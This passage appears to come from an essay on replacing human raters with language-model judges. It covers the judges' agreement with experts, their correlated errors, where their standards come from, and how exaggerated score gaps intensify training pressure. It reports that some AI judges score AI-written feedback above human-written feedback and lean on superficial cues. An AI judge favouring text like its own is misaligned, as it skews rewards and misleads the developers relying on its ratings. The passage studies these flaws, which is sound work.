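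A reader of the post also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. One suggestion was to have teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions and compare their answers. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it slightly. That would set ε near the highest value at which the debates are still useful, which may be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong.

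### Replacing raters with AI judges

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model acting as a judge. The model reads a written principle or a list of criteria, then scores an answer or chooses between two. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a 2023 study found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks.

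Later results vary widely by task and model. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three AI judges with the majority view of three human experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9% and Claude Sonnet 4 50.0%. Adjusted for chance agreement, their scores were 0.44, 0.27 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few samples, each percentage could easily be off by eight or nine points.

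In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of three human raters for image generation, but at only 0.17 for outreach and 0.16 for making up acronyms. How much people agree with one another limits how high such correlations can be, so the judge's errors may not account for all of the shortfall.

A high correlation can also mislead. The judge in *EuroExec* (2026) matched human evaluators better than they matched each other, but it scored the best models too high and the worst too low. If a developer used such scores as rewards, the exaggeration would make training push harder towards high scores. For example, doubling every gap between scores has the same effect on an ideally trained model as doubling β, the strength of that push.

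Some differences between AI judges and people run consistently in one direction. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judges' preferences differed substantially from people's and sometimes depended on superficial features such as an answer's length or a citation's year. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), an AI judge scored teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and AI-written feedback higher. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research that links this favouritism partly to how familiar a text is to the judge. Zhang and colleagues reported that human annotators also prefer familiar text, so switching to AI judges may not restore variety to a chatbot's answers.

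Agreement with human raters is an odd test for a judge that is meant to avoid their mistakes. Suppose raters wrongly prefer the agreeable reply in 10% of comparisons and are right in the rest. A judge that copied them would score 100%, while a perfect judge would score 90%. An agreement rate of 80% doesn't show whether the judge or the raters were wrong in the other 20%.

### Errors that AI judges share

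Using several judges helps less than you would expect from their number, because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges' choices between pairs of answers with trusted labels. Ten judges, built from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula used earlier for raters under shared stress, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

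Stronger models made fewer errors, but their errors overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, a vote among the three was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. Buying judgments from three companies therefore gives a developer little protection against a shared bias.

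Part of that correlation could come from wrong labels. If 3% of the trusted labels were wrong and all three judges chose the better answer each time, all three would be marked wrong on the same items. With an overall error rate of 8%, these shared errors alone would produce a correlation of about 0.36, even if the judges' real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their estimate for the ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels would have little effect.

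People seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth four to six independent ones, while nine models' labels were worth only a little over two. But this comparison can't detect a bias that most people share, because the right answer was defined as the one most of the 100 people chose.

### Where the judges' standards came from

AI judges learn from text that people wrote and often from ratings that people gave. They may also learn from other models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose labels came from AI. The original raters' preferences could therefore pass through several models and reach a chatbot whose developer never hired a rater.

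It is unclear how much of the judges' shared error arose in this way. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a form of reinforcement learning, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. So this kind of training doesn't by itself explain why the strongest models make the same errors. Similar training text could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

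If a company publishes its written principles, outsiders can see part of the standard and object to specific principles, which they can't do with a contractor's private instructions to raters. The principles are also normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since a developer can write that truth matters more than agreement without inferring it from anyone's choices.

The judge still has to interpret a principle, however, and its interpretation comes from its training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, all three judges applied the written criteria more strictly than the experts did, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. Kohli's nine models similarly differed from people in how they applied the word "contradiction". On the sentence pairs that all nine got wrong, about half of the errors came from using that label when most people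 had not. A developer could define the word more narrowly, but would need people to label some pairs by the new definition to check whether the models followed it.
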